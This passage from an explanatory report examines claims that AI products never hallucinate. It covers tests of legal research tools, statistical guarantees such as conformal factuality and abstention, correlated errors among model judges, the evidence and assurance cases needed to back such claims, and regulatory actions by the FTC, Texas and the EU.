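Incomplete answers are refusals and answers that cite no source for their main claims. The last column and the range for Ask Practical Law AI were calculated from the published percentages. They show that Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate looks similar to Lexis+ AI's only because Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers.

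Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. That citation was real, so the answer would not break a promise that covers only whether linked cases exist. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could also keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

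Even if all 202 questions had been answered without error, the upper limit on the error rate would have been about 1.5%, so the test could not have established a claim of "hallucination-free". A much smaller sample can refute such a claim, because one confirmed error within its scope is enough.

The percentages don't estimate how often lawyers receive false answers, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose challenging questions, and they acknowledge that only the vendors know what users typically ask. Westlaw's answers were also longer than Lexis+ AI's, averaging 350 words compared with 219, which gave them more chances to include an error.

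The vendors disputed parts of the study. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters had refused three requests to test Westlaw's tool, and granted access only after the researchers published their first results. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told Lerner, a legal technology reporter, that law firms should use their purchasing power to make vendors publish benchmark results.

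A newer test reuses the Stanford questions. Steno, a company that promotes the work on its own site, says the test checked about 1,800 citations from nine frontier models against a public database of court opinions. The checks cover whether each case exists, whether it supports the statement and whether a later court has overruled it. The test covers general-purpose models, so it doesn't show how current legal products perform.

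### How the vendors changed their wording

In June 2026, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin compared old and new versions of vendors' web pages in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. He thinks the Stanford results are too old to use against today's tools, which he considers much better, but he calls it foolish to claim that models never hallucinate.

LexisNexis changed the title of a 2024 post from "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations" and removed the opening paragraph, which made the same claim. The original post remained on its Australian site. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had said that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters later promised only to reduce hallucinations and told users to verify the results. vLex replaced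 a section on "safeguarding against hallucination" with advice to trust but verify. UnlikelyAI led its marketing with "hallucination-free" in 2025 but later dropped the term.

These edits show that companies with access to their own test data no longer wanted to make the absolute claim, though they don't show the tools' error rates. Charlotin found less overclaiming than he had expected. Harvey, one of the earliest companies in the field, seems never to have promised hallucination-free output, and in October 2024 it published a benchmark on the subject.

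At least one customer relied on LexisNexis's original paragraph. A party in an American court case quoted it to explain why they had trusted the company's citations, and the attorney received a $3,500 fine.

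## Statistical guarantees with a stated error rate

Some statistical methods let a developer choose an error rate and adjust the system until a theorem guarantees that rate, whereas an error-free test measures the system as it is. These methods don't require translating anything into formal logic, but they allow a stated share of false answers. Most of them build on conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold on almost any score.

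### Conformal factuality step by step

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete doubtful claims from an answer until the rest is probably all true. The developer first has to set a threshold:

1. Collect a set of calibration questions and have the language model answer them.
2. Split each answer into separate claims.
3. Score each claim, for example by sampling five more answers and counting how many of them contain it.
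4. Have people label each claim true or false.
5. For each question, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
6. Sort these thresholds and choose one that is high enough for the target error rate.

When a user asks a new question, the software splits and scores the answer in the same way, deletes the claims that score below the threshold, and merges the rest into a new text. Here is an invented calibration answer about an engineer.

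| Claim | Found in how many of five other answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was Danish | 5 | True |
| She designed bridges | 5 | True |
| She was born in 1861 | 4 | True |
| She studied in Berlin | 3 | False |
| She taught in Aarhus | 2 | True |

For this question, the threshold has to be just above 3 to remove the false claim about Berlin, and that also removes the true claim about Aarhus. If the false claim had appeared in all five other answers, removing it would have required deleting every claim.

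With n calibration questions and a target error rate α, the method uses the kth smallest threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 questions and a 10% target, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the method uses the 91st smallest threshold. The proof relies on symmetry. A new question also has a lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows. If the question comes from the same source as the other 100, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 91 is 91/101, or about 90.1%, and in that case every claim the software keeps is true.

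The guarantee applies to whole answers, so at least 90% of them should contain no false claim. It holds for any score, even a random one, because the labels provide information about the world that internal metrics lack. A poor score only makes the method delete more true claims.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. With calibration sets of 100 independent questions, the true rate varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An unlucky developer could therefore end up with a rate of about 86% without knowing it.

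Mohri and Hashimoto also assume that merging the retained claims into new text neither adds nor removes claims, but they use GPT-4 for this step, and it could add something false. A cautious developer could show users the list of retained claims instead. The Licensing Oracle releases the whole answer even if its extractor misses a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's method avoids this weakness because it builds the new text only from the claims it found and kept, so a claim that the splitting step misses should not reach the user.

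### Why the target cannot be zero

For 100 calibration questions and a target of 0.5%, the formula gives k = ⌈100.495⌉ = 101. The 100 questions give only 100 thresholds, so the method can meet the target only by deleting every claim. The smallest usable target is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.99% for 100 questions. At that target the method uses the highest of the 100 thresholds, so a single calibration answer with a false claim near the top of the scale can make it delete almost every claim.

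A target of one error in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled questions. A test for the same rate would need 30,000 error-free answers and would give 95% confidence in one particular system, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets. If the target is zero, k is always n + 1, so however many questions the developer labels, the method deletes every claim and behaves like the program that always prints "I don't know".

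### What the deletions cost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors.

About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies contained no false claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. For questions people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

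The shortened answers can still be useful. GPT-4 described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a Romanian activist and historian, and added details about his party and his opposition to Soviet policies. Filtering left only his years of birth and death, his origin in Bessarabia and his political activism.

Medical answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that an average of 24% of the claims remained with a 10% error target. They raised this to 39% by learning how best to combine four scores. Current models make fewer errors on many tests and might lose fewer claims, but the limit of 1/(n + 1) doesn't depend on the model.

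### Declining whole answers

A developer can also calibrate the decision whether to answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro answer each question once and then sampled ten more answers. They asked the model how many of the ten matched the first, and used its token probabilities to compute an expected number of matches. The system declines to answer if this number is below a threshold.

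To set the threshold, let W be the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 calibration questions and a 10% target, the system may get at most nine wrong. If the target α is below 1/(n + 1), the system has to decline every question even when W = 0. In the experiments with a 5% target, the system declined every test question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions. It began to answer with 20, since 1/21 is just under 5%.

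The table gives results for the largest calibration sets. Temporal Sequences is a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them. TriviaQA contains trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Test and target | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Questions declined | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
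| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |

The system met its target every time, but about one in five of the answers it gave to trivia questions were wrong. The theorem limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. Users probably care more about wrong answers as a share of the answers given. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid that measure because their proof needs a quantity that can only fall as the threshold rises, and this share can increase.

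The choice of score again affects only how many questions the system can answer. On Temporal Sequences with a 5% target, the system declined 61% of questions when the score was based on token probability and 33% when it was based on matching. On TriviaQA, token probability did slightly better than matching with a 10% target and slightly worse with a 20% target.

A simpler score, the count of matching answers, failed on TriviaQA. With a 10% target and 800 calibration questions, the system declined every question. This was probably because more than 10% of the questions drew a wrong answer that all ten extra samples repeated, so the system could meet the target only by declining everything. Semantic entropy also fails to detect these self-consistent errors.

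### Where the questions and labels come from

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally probable. This holds if all the questions are drawn independently at random from the same source, but not if a vendor calibrates on questions written by its staff and then sells the product to hospitals.

Cherian and colleagues list this as a limitation, since users' questions may change over time. Their method can allow for kinds of change that the developer specified in advance, but they write that other changes require further research.

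The world can also change while the questions stay the same. If Anna Berg, the mayor in the earlier example, loses the election after the developer labels the answers, the threshold will still let her name through. The developer would have to label the answers again to restore the guarantee.

The guarantee also requires correct labels, and what counts as correct depends on the standard the labellers used. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates Mohri and Hashimoto's standard, under which a claim passes if a reference set of true claims implies it. If the reference is an encyclopedia article, the method guarantees agreement with that article, including any mistakes in it.

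Labelling thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so researchers often automate it. For their medical test, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label whether a reference answer supported each claim, and some of the reference answers were themselves written by a language model. The 90% therefore describes agreement with GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels. If GPT-3.5-Turbo labels a certain kind of false claim as supported, the calibration counts those claims as true and does nothing to remove them.

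Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated how far the true error rate could exceed the measured one because of such mistakes. They checked 100 automatic verdicts by hand for each test. For TriviaQA they found no mistakes and concluded that the true rate should be at most one percentage point higher than the measured rate. For Temporal Sequences they found four, which raised that limit to five points. The measured rate there was 8.2%, so the true rate could be about 13%, above the 10% target.

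### Averages that hide failures

Even when every assumption holds, an average can hide a group of users for whom the system always fails. Suppose 90% of questions to a medical assistant concern common diseases and 10% concern rare ones.

| | Share of questions | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 90% | 0% |
| Rare diseases | 10% | 100% |
| All questions | 100% | 10% |

This system satisfies a 10% guarantee, even though every patient with a rare disease receives a false statement. If it is used at a specialist clinic where half of the questions concern rare diseases, the error rate rises to 50%.

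Mathematicians have proved that no method can usefully guarantee the ideal, a 10% limit for every possible question, without strong assumptions about the data. Cherian and colleagues therefore guarantee the rate within groups that the developer defines in advance, such as medical topics. The simplest way is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. They instead fit all the thresholds together by regression, which also works when groups overlap.

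A guarantee for each group also covers changes in the mix of questions. If errors stay below 10% for both common and rare diseases, they stay below 10% at the specialist clinic too. The guarantee does not cover groups that nobody defined, and each group needs enough labelled questions. Calibrating 20 groups separately to a 1% target takes at least 99 labelled questions per group, or 1,980 in total.

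Cherian and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouping people by how many views their Wikipedia pages had. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for little-known people. The group method held the error rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

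However, that experiment counted a biography as a failure only if it contained more than three false claims. The researchers allowed up to three because the available scores predicted truth so poorly for biographies. A reader who saw only "90% guaranteed" would probably not expect this allowance.

They also let the stated probability vary from answer to answer. For medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and then reported the probability that the remaining text was free of errors. These probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", filtering at 90% removed nearly the whole answer, while lowering the stated probability to 63% kept almost all of it. Users can then judge how far to trust the answer, though few vendors would want to advertise a 37% chance that it contains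 an error.

### Repeated answers and voting judges

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) promise an "arbitrarily low" error rate without a calibration set. They consider tasks with a fixed input and a definite right answer, such as finding the sixth word of a sentence. They run each task N times and ask a language model to judge each answer.

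If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, all N runs are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. On one task, a small Qwen model was right 33% of the time, so ten independent runs would all be wrong about 1.8% of the time (0.67^10 ≈ 0.018). At least one of the ten answers is therefore probably right, but the system still has to identify which one.

Suppose the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. At p = 0.33, about 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong. More runs don't lower this share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same ratio. Rautenberg and Schippkus therefore pass the accepted answers to a panel of further judges and keep those that a majority accepts. With 17 judges of the same quality, the chance of choosing a wrong answer is about 0.8% by their formula.

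Their experiments matched the formulas closely, but the judges were simulated by a program that had the correct labels and flipped each one independently with a probability of 25%. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic for independent votes but cannot show whether real judges vote independently. Rautenberg and Schippkus nevertheless conclude that independence is an appropriate assumption, at least for such simple tasks.

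It is reasonable to treat the repeated answers as independent draws from the same model if the software starts each run afresh and samples tokens at random. The theorem requires p, the probability of a correct answer, to be above zero, so it excludes tasks that the model never gets right.

The assumption is much less plausible for the judges. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of answers. If its mistakes are random, nine votes will usually correct them. But if a misconception makes it wrong every time on the same 10% of answers, all nine votes will be wrong on those answers, and the panel's error rate will still be 10%. Starting each vote in a fresh conversation doesn't help, because the misconception is in the model's parameters.

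A panel of different models can also share some errors. Each judge in the table has an assumed error rate of 10%. In the last column, all the judges are wrong on the same 2% of items, and their other errors are independent.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if judges share errors on 2% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
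| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0% | Approaches 2% |

With nine judges, the shared errors make the panel wrong about 23 times as often as it would be if the judges erred independently. Adding more judges cannot bring the panel's error rate below 2%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Measurements suggest that language models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, about 1.3% of the total. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options on each of these questions, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was usually higher and varied widely. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

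*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement has an obvious explanation, such as one model being built on another. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. A vendor that switches to more accurate judges may therefore reduce the total number of errors while increasing the share that the judges have in common.

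*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether voting among models improves accuracy. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often missed a correct answer that was available. The comparison with the best model may exaggerate the effect of shared errors, since weaker models also had votes.

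These studies measured models answering questions, and models may share more or fewer errors when they judge someone else's answer. A vendor can measure the panel's error rate by running the whole panel on answers that people have labelled and counting the wrong verdicts. That count would include any shared errors, so the vendor would not need to assume that the models' errors are independent. Supporting the 0.09% in the table would take about 3,400 verdicts on labelled answers, all of them correct.

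## The evidence a claim of complete factuality should supply

A company's claim of complete factuality covers every answer its system gives, including answers nobody has checked. Customers can judge the claim only if the company publishes enough for outsiders to test the six premises. The eleven items below are a proposal, not an official standard, and a company that promises less can publish less.

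### What to publish

1. The specification. The company should say whether it promises factuality or faithfulness, and publish the rules its graders follow, including those for outdated facts, omissions and refusals. If the rules are vague, it can define away any error that someone finds later.
2. The domain. This means the topics, languages and kinds of request that the claim covers, and what the system does with other requests. Without a published boundary, the company can dismiss every counterexample as out of scope.
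3. The frozen version. The company should identify the exact model, instructions, document index and settings that it tested, and sell that version. If it replaces the model, the old results describe a product that customers no longer use.
4. The proof and its assumptions. A company that writes "provably" should publish the whole theorem, if possible in a form that software can check. It should also give evidence that each assumption holds for the deployed product.
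5. Coverage. Customers need to know how many real requests the system answers, declines or passes to a person. The company should break these figures down by topic, because an overall figure can hide a topic on which the system almost never answers.
6. The test questions. Someone outside the development team should draw these at random from customers' actual questions after the company freezes the version, so that developers can't tune the system to them. A second set should contain questions designed to cause errors, such as ones with false premises. The company should report the two sets separately, because only the random set shows how often customers receive false answers.
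7. The graders. They should be independent of the company and should not know which system wrote an answer. The company should plant errors in hard answers as well as easy ones, and publish the share that the graders catch.
8. Every run. The company should disclose the versions it tested and discarded, the questions it excluded and the number of retries before each answer. If it registers its test plan in advance, as the Stanford researchers registered their legal questions, readers can tell when a run is missing.
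9. Access. Outside researchers should be free to put their own questions to the frozen version and publish the results without the company's permission.
10. Monitoring. After release, graders should keep checking a random sample of live answers, because facts and customers' questions change. Complaints are a poor substitute, since customers seldom report an error that they believed.
11. The finding that would make the company withdraw the claim. For "never hallucinates", one confirmed error in the domain is enough. For a claimed error rate, the company should name a number of errors in advance.

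Suppose a company claims at most one wrong answer in 1,000 and has graders check 1,000 answers a month. Even if the claim is true, they will sometimes find two or three errors by chance. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, they will find five or more in about 0.4% of months, so the company could promise to withdraw the claim if that happens. An outsider should decide whether a disputed answer counts as an error, because the company has an interest in the decision.

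Some of this material has to stay private, because customers' questions may contain medical or financial details and developers could tune later versions to any test questions the company published. An independent auditor can keep the questions confidential and publish the grading rules and the counts.

### Arranging the material as an assurance case

A company that publishes all eleven items still has to explain why they support its claim. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this in an assurance case, which they call a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

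*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the main parts of an assurance case. A claim asserts that something has a property, such as "The train is safe". Evidence establishes facts relevant to the claim, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports it. A defeater is a doubt about any of these parts.

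*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case must state the conditions under which it is valid, and that the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. It also requires the case to show that the system is safe enough, not just that the design follows a standard or that the developers used the best available tests. By the same reasoning, a factuality case has to reach a conclusion about false answers, and describing the product's safeguards would not be enough.

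Suppose a company claims that at most one in 1,000 answers from version 4 of its tax assistant contains a false statement. Its case could rest on five smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The grading rules cover the falsehoods that matter to taxpayers | Tax advisers reviewed the rules | The rules ignore misleading omissions |
| The test questions represent customers' questions | An auditor drew them at random from a year of records | A new tax law has changed what customers ask |
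| The graders catch at least 80% of errors | They caught that share of planted errors | The system's real errors are harder to spot |
| The graders found no errors in 3,750 answers | The auditor holds the grading records | The company left out an earlier run |
| Customers use the version that the auditor tested | Release records show no changes | The supplier of the model updated it without notice |

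If the graders catch 80% of errors and find none in 3,750 answers, the error rate is at most about 3/(3,750 × 0.8), or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The first claim means that the graders are counting the right errors, and the second and fifth mean that the test result also holds for customers.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for AI safety cases for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A vendor makes the same mistake if it goes straight from "we found no hallucinations in our tests" to "our system does not hallucinate".

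In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask the people who write a case to search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Some engineers report progress as a count, such as nine defeaters resolved out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method doesn't define how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater. Resolving nine out of ten doesn't mean the claim is 90% likely to be true, because a company could list nine trivial defeaters and leave the serious one unresolved. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend including outside challengers to look for flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

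Barrett and colleagues also examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks in which seven components all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). If the five claims about the tax assistant were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 77%. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on every component having to hold, and that several separate arguments for the same claim could give more confidence in it.

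A developer can make a very strong claim, in which confidence may be lower, or a weaker claim, in which confidence may be higher. A vendor with good test results but no proof would do better to make the weaker claim.

Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that assurance cases can create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that assurance cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They also object to turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards, because a case should fit its context. The eleven items have the same weakness, since a company could supply all of them and still have a bad argument.

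Feakins and colleagues think that many AI safety cases start too late. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test aircraft didn't crash. A factuality case should likewise begin with design decisions, such as which sources the assistant may use and which questions it must decline. A test that finds no errors would then support an explanation of why errors should be rare.

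### The strongest wording for each kind of evidence

A company can also start from the evidence it has and choose wording to match. The table lists the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| An internal metric | "The average score on this test was 0.98", with the formula |
| Fixed gates that every output must pass | "Every released answer passed these checks", with the rules |
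| A test that the developer designed and marked | "We found no errors in n cases" |
| A random sample of n customer questions, all answered, with no errors found by independent graders who catch a share s of errors | "With 95% confidence, at most about 3/(n × s) of answers to such questions are wrong" |
| A conformal threshold set with correctly labelled questions from the same source | "On average, at least 90% of answers to such questions contain no false claim" |
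| A proof that a kernel accepted | "This conclusion follows from these premises" |
| A proof about the whole system, with evidence for every assumption | "Proved for this domain under these assumptions" |

No known evidence supports the claim that a system answering open-ended questions never hallucinates. For a narrow system, the evidence in the last row may support the claim that it never gives an unacceptable answer in the stated domain, if the assumptions appear beside the claim. A company that puts "zero hallucinations" in the headline and the assumptions in a footnote is still likely to mislead people who read only the headline.

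### An invented announcement

Imagine that a company selling an assistant for household insurance makes this announcement:

> Our assistant provably never hallucinates. It has a coherence score of 0.98, checks every answer with twelve deterministic gates, and completed 5,000 internal tests without a flag.

Calling hallucination "provably" solved requires a theorem, and the announcement doesn't include one. Engineers may be able to prove from the code that every released answer passed all twelve gates, but that would not show the answers are true.

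The coherence score has no stated formula. If it is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning, it measures only consistency. If the company means that each answer has a 98% chance of being right, it should expect about 100 wrong answers in 5,000, which contradicts its claim of zero.

How much safer twelve gates are than one depends on which errors they miss. If each gate independently missed half of all errors, only one error in 4,096 would get past all twelve. But if 10% of errors are of a kind that no rule covers, such as a misread exclusion in the policy, at least 10% will get through however many gates the company adds.

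The value of the 5,000 tests depends on who chose the questions and what counts as a flag.

| How the company ran the tests | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random customer questions, all answered, and graders who catch every error | 0.06%, or about one in 1,700 |
| The same questions, but graders who catch 40% of errors | 0.15%, or about one in 670 |
| 250 random questions in 20 wordings each, if the rewording adds no information | 1.2%, or about one in 80 |
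| Any questions, with only the gates checking the answers | No limit |

The last row is a real possibility, because "flag" may mean that a gate blocked an answer. If it does, the test can't show whether the assistant made no errors or made errors that the gates all missed.

From what it has now, the company could truthfully write:

> Our assistant answers questions about household insurance. Software applies twelve fixed checks to every answer, and we publish the rules. In 5,000 tests we designed ourselves, the software flagged no answers. We have not yet measured how often the answers are wrong.

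Few marketing departments would approve the last sentence, but the company could replace it by commissioning an audit. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 customer questions at random. The assistant answers 820 and passes 180 to staff. Graders who catch 80% of planted errors find four answers with a false statement. The detected rate is about 0.5%, and the 95% upper limit, after allowing for missed errors, is about 1.4%. The company could then write:

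> In September, independent graders checked a random sample of 1,000 customer questions. Our assistant answered 820 and passed the rest to our staff. The graders found four wrong answers. Allowing for errors they may have missed, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of its answers to such questions are wrong.

This claim is much more useful to an insurer than the original, because the insurer can compare the error rate with that of its own staff and estimate how many requests the staff will still have to handle.

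### Pieces Technologies

The closest legal precedent concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) says that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals.

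The announcement doesn't give a rate that the investigators measured. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal, a publication about health privacy, that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Because the parties settled, the case doesn't establish the true rate.

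The settlement shows what the state wanted from such a claim. Pieces' advertising must disclose the definitions of its metrics, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Alternatively, an auditor can substantiate the claims, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that Pieces must disclose known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, and must not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or how it measures accuracy. The terms run through 2029, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end them after one year.

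The definition matters because "severe" excludes an unknown number of lesser errors. A rate of one in 100,000 is also very hard to support. Even if each summary counts as one case, supporting it takes about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe error. At ten minutes each, checking them would take an expert roughly 30 years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries to sample from, since it had generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At exactly one in 100,000, about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination.

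### Federal cases on AI accuracy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has applied the same principle to other AI products. Workado advertised a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC's complaint of April 2025 cited independent testing that found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had said it developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. A high score on academic writing would not have supported a claim about other kinds of text.

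The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC says Workado may make claims about how well its detector works only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and file compliance reports. The security news site CyberScoop quotes a requirement to consider the "entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so a company shouldn't be able to rely on one favourable test and ignore the others. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

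The order doesn't specify how many test cases are enough or how sensitive graders must be. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for such evidence are still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Two other FTC cases concern claims of accuracy and independent testing. In January 2025 the FTC finalized an order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and the most accurate on the market. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) also describes a November 2024 settlement with a company that had helped design a supposedly third-party test and removed negative findings from the report. The FTC required the company to let its clients cancel their contracts. "Independently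 tested" is therefore weak support for a claim unless the company also says who designed the test and who edited the results.

The FTC continued its enforcement in 2025, bringing more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities by Holland & Knight's (2026) count. The firm also notes scrutiny of claims aimed at business customers, which matters for hallucination claims because hospitals, law firms and insurers are typical buyers. *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026) discusses a settlement with Cox Media Group, which had wanted customers to believe it was responsible for the ads people see for products they have just talked about.

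The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It concerns companies that put other aims ahead of accuracy, rather than companies that overstate an accuracy rate. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, the proposal would let a company keep a system designed this way if it met a disclosure standard. The statement was still a proposal on 31 July 2026, when the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) submitted a comment on behalf of the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia.

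### The European Union's accuracy rules

The EU's AI Act regulates accuracy regardless of what a company advertises. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure and doesn't require systems to be free from error. It calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

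These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary customer-service chatbot may not count as high-risk.

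The practical meaning of "appropriate" is unsettled. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, identifies open questions about the accuracy provision and describes the broad range of technologies and uses the Act covers as a central difficulty. A provider could declare 98% accuracy without saying whether abstentions count as errors, so the required metric is useful only if the provider also defines it. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

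### The comparison with human experts

A vendor might object that no doctor or lawyer could meet this standard. Human experts make mistakes, can't prove that their next answer will be true, and seldom publish their error rates. If customers insisted on all eleven items before using any AI system, they might reject one that makes fewer errors than the people it would assist.

The objection is weak because the standard applies only to AI products that are claimed to be completely factual. Patients would be right to demand the same kind of evidence from a doctor who claimed never to make a mistake. A vendor can reduce the evidence it needs by making a weaker claim.

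A vendor that thinks its system is better than human experts can test that directly. Suppose a pharmacy chain gives the same 1,000 customer questions to its pharmacists and to an assistant, and blind graders find 20 wrong answers from the pharmacists and 10 from the assistant. The result is promising, but if the answers are independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if both had the same error rate. If the pharmacists made 40 errors and the assistant 20 on 2,000 questions, that probability would fall to about 1%. The chain could reasonably say that the assistant made half as many errors as its pharmacists on these questions. That claim would need no proof, and the assistant's 20 errors would not refute it.

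The chain should also compare the kinds of errors that the pharmacists and the assistant make. Ten mistakes about opening hours would be less serious than one wrong dose. Pharmacists in different branches will tend to make different mistakes, while an assistant that is wrong about one medicine may give the same wrong answer in every branch until someone notices.
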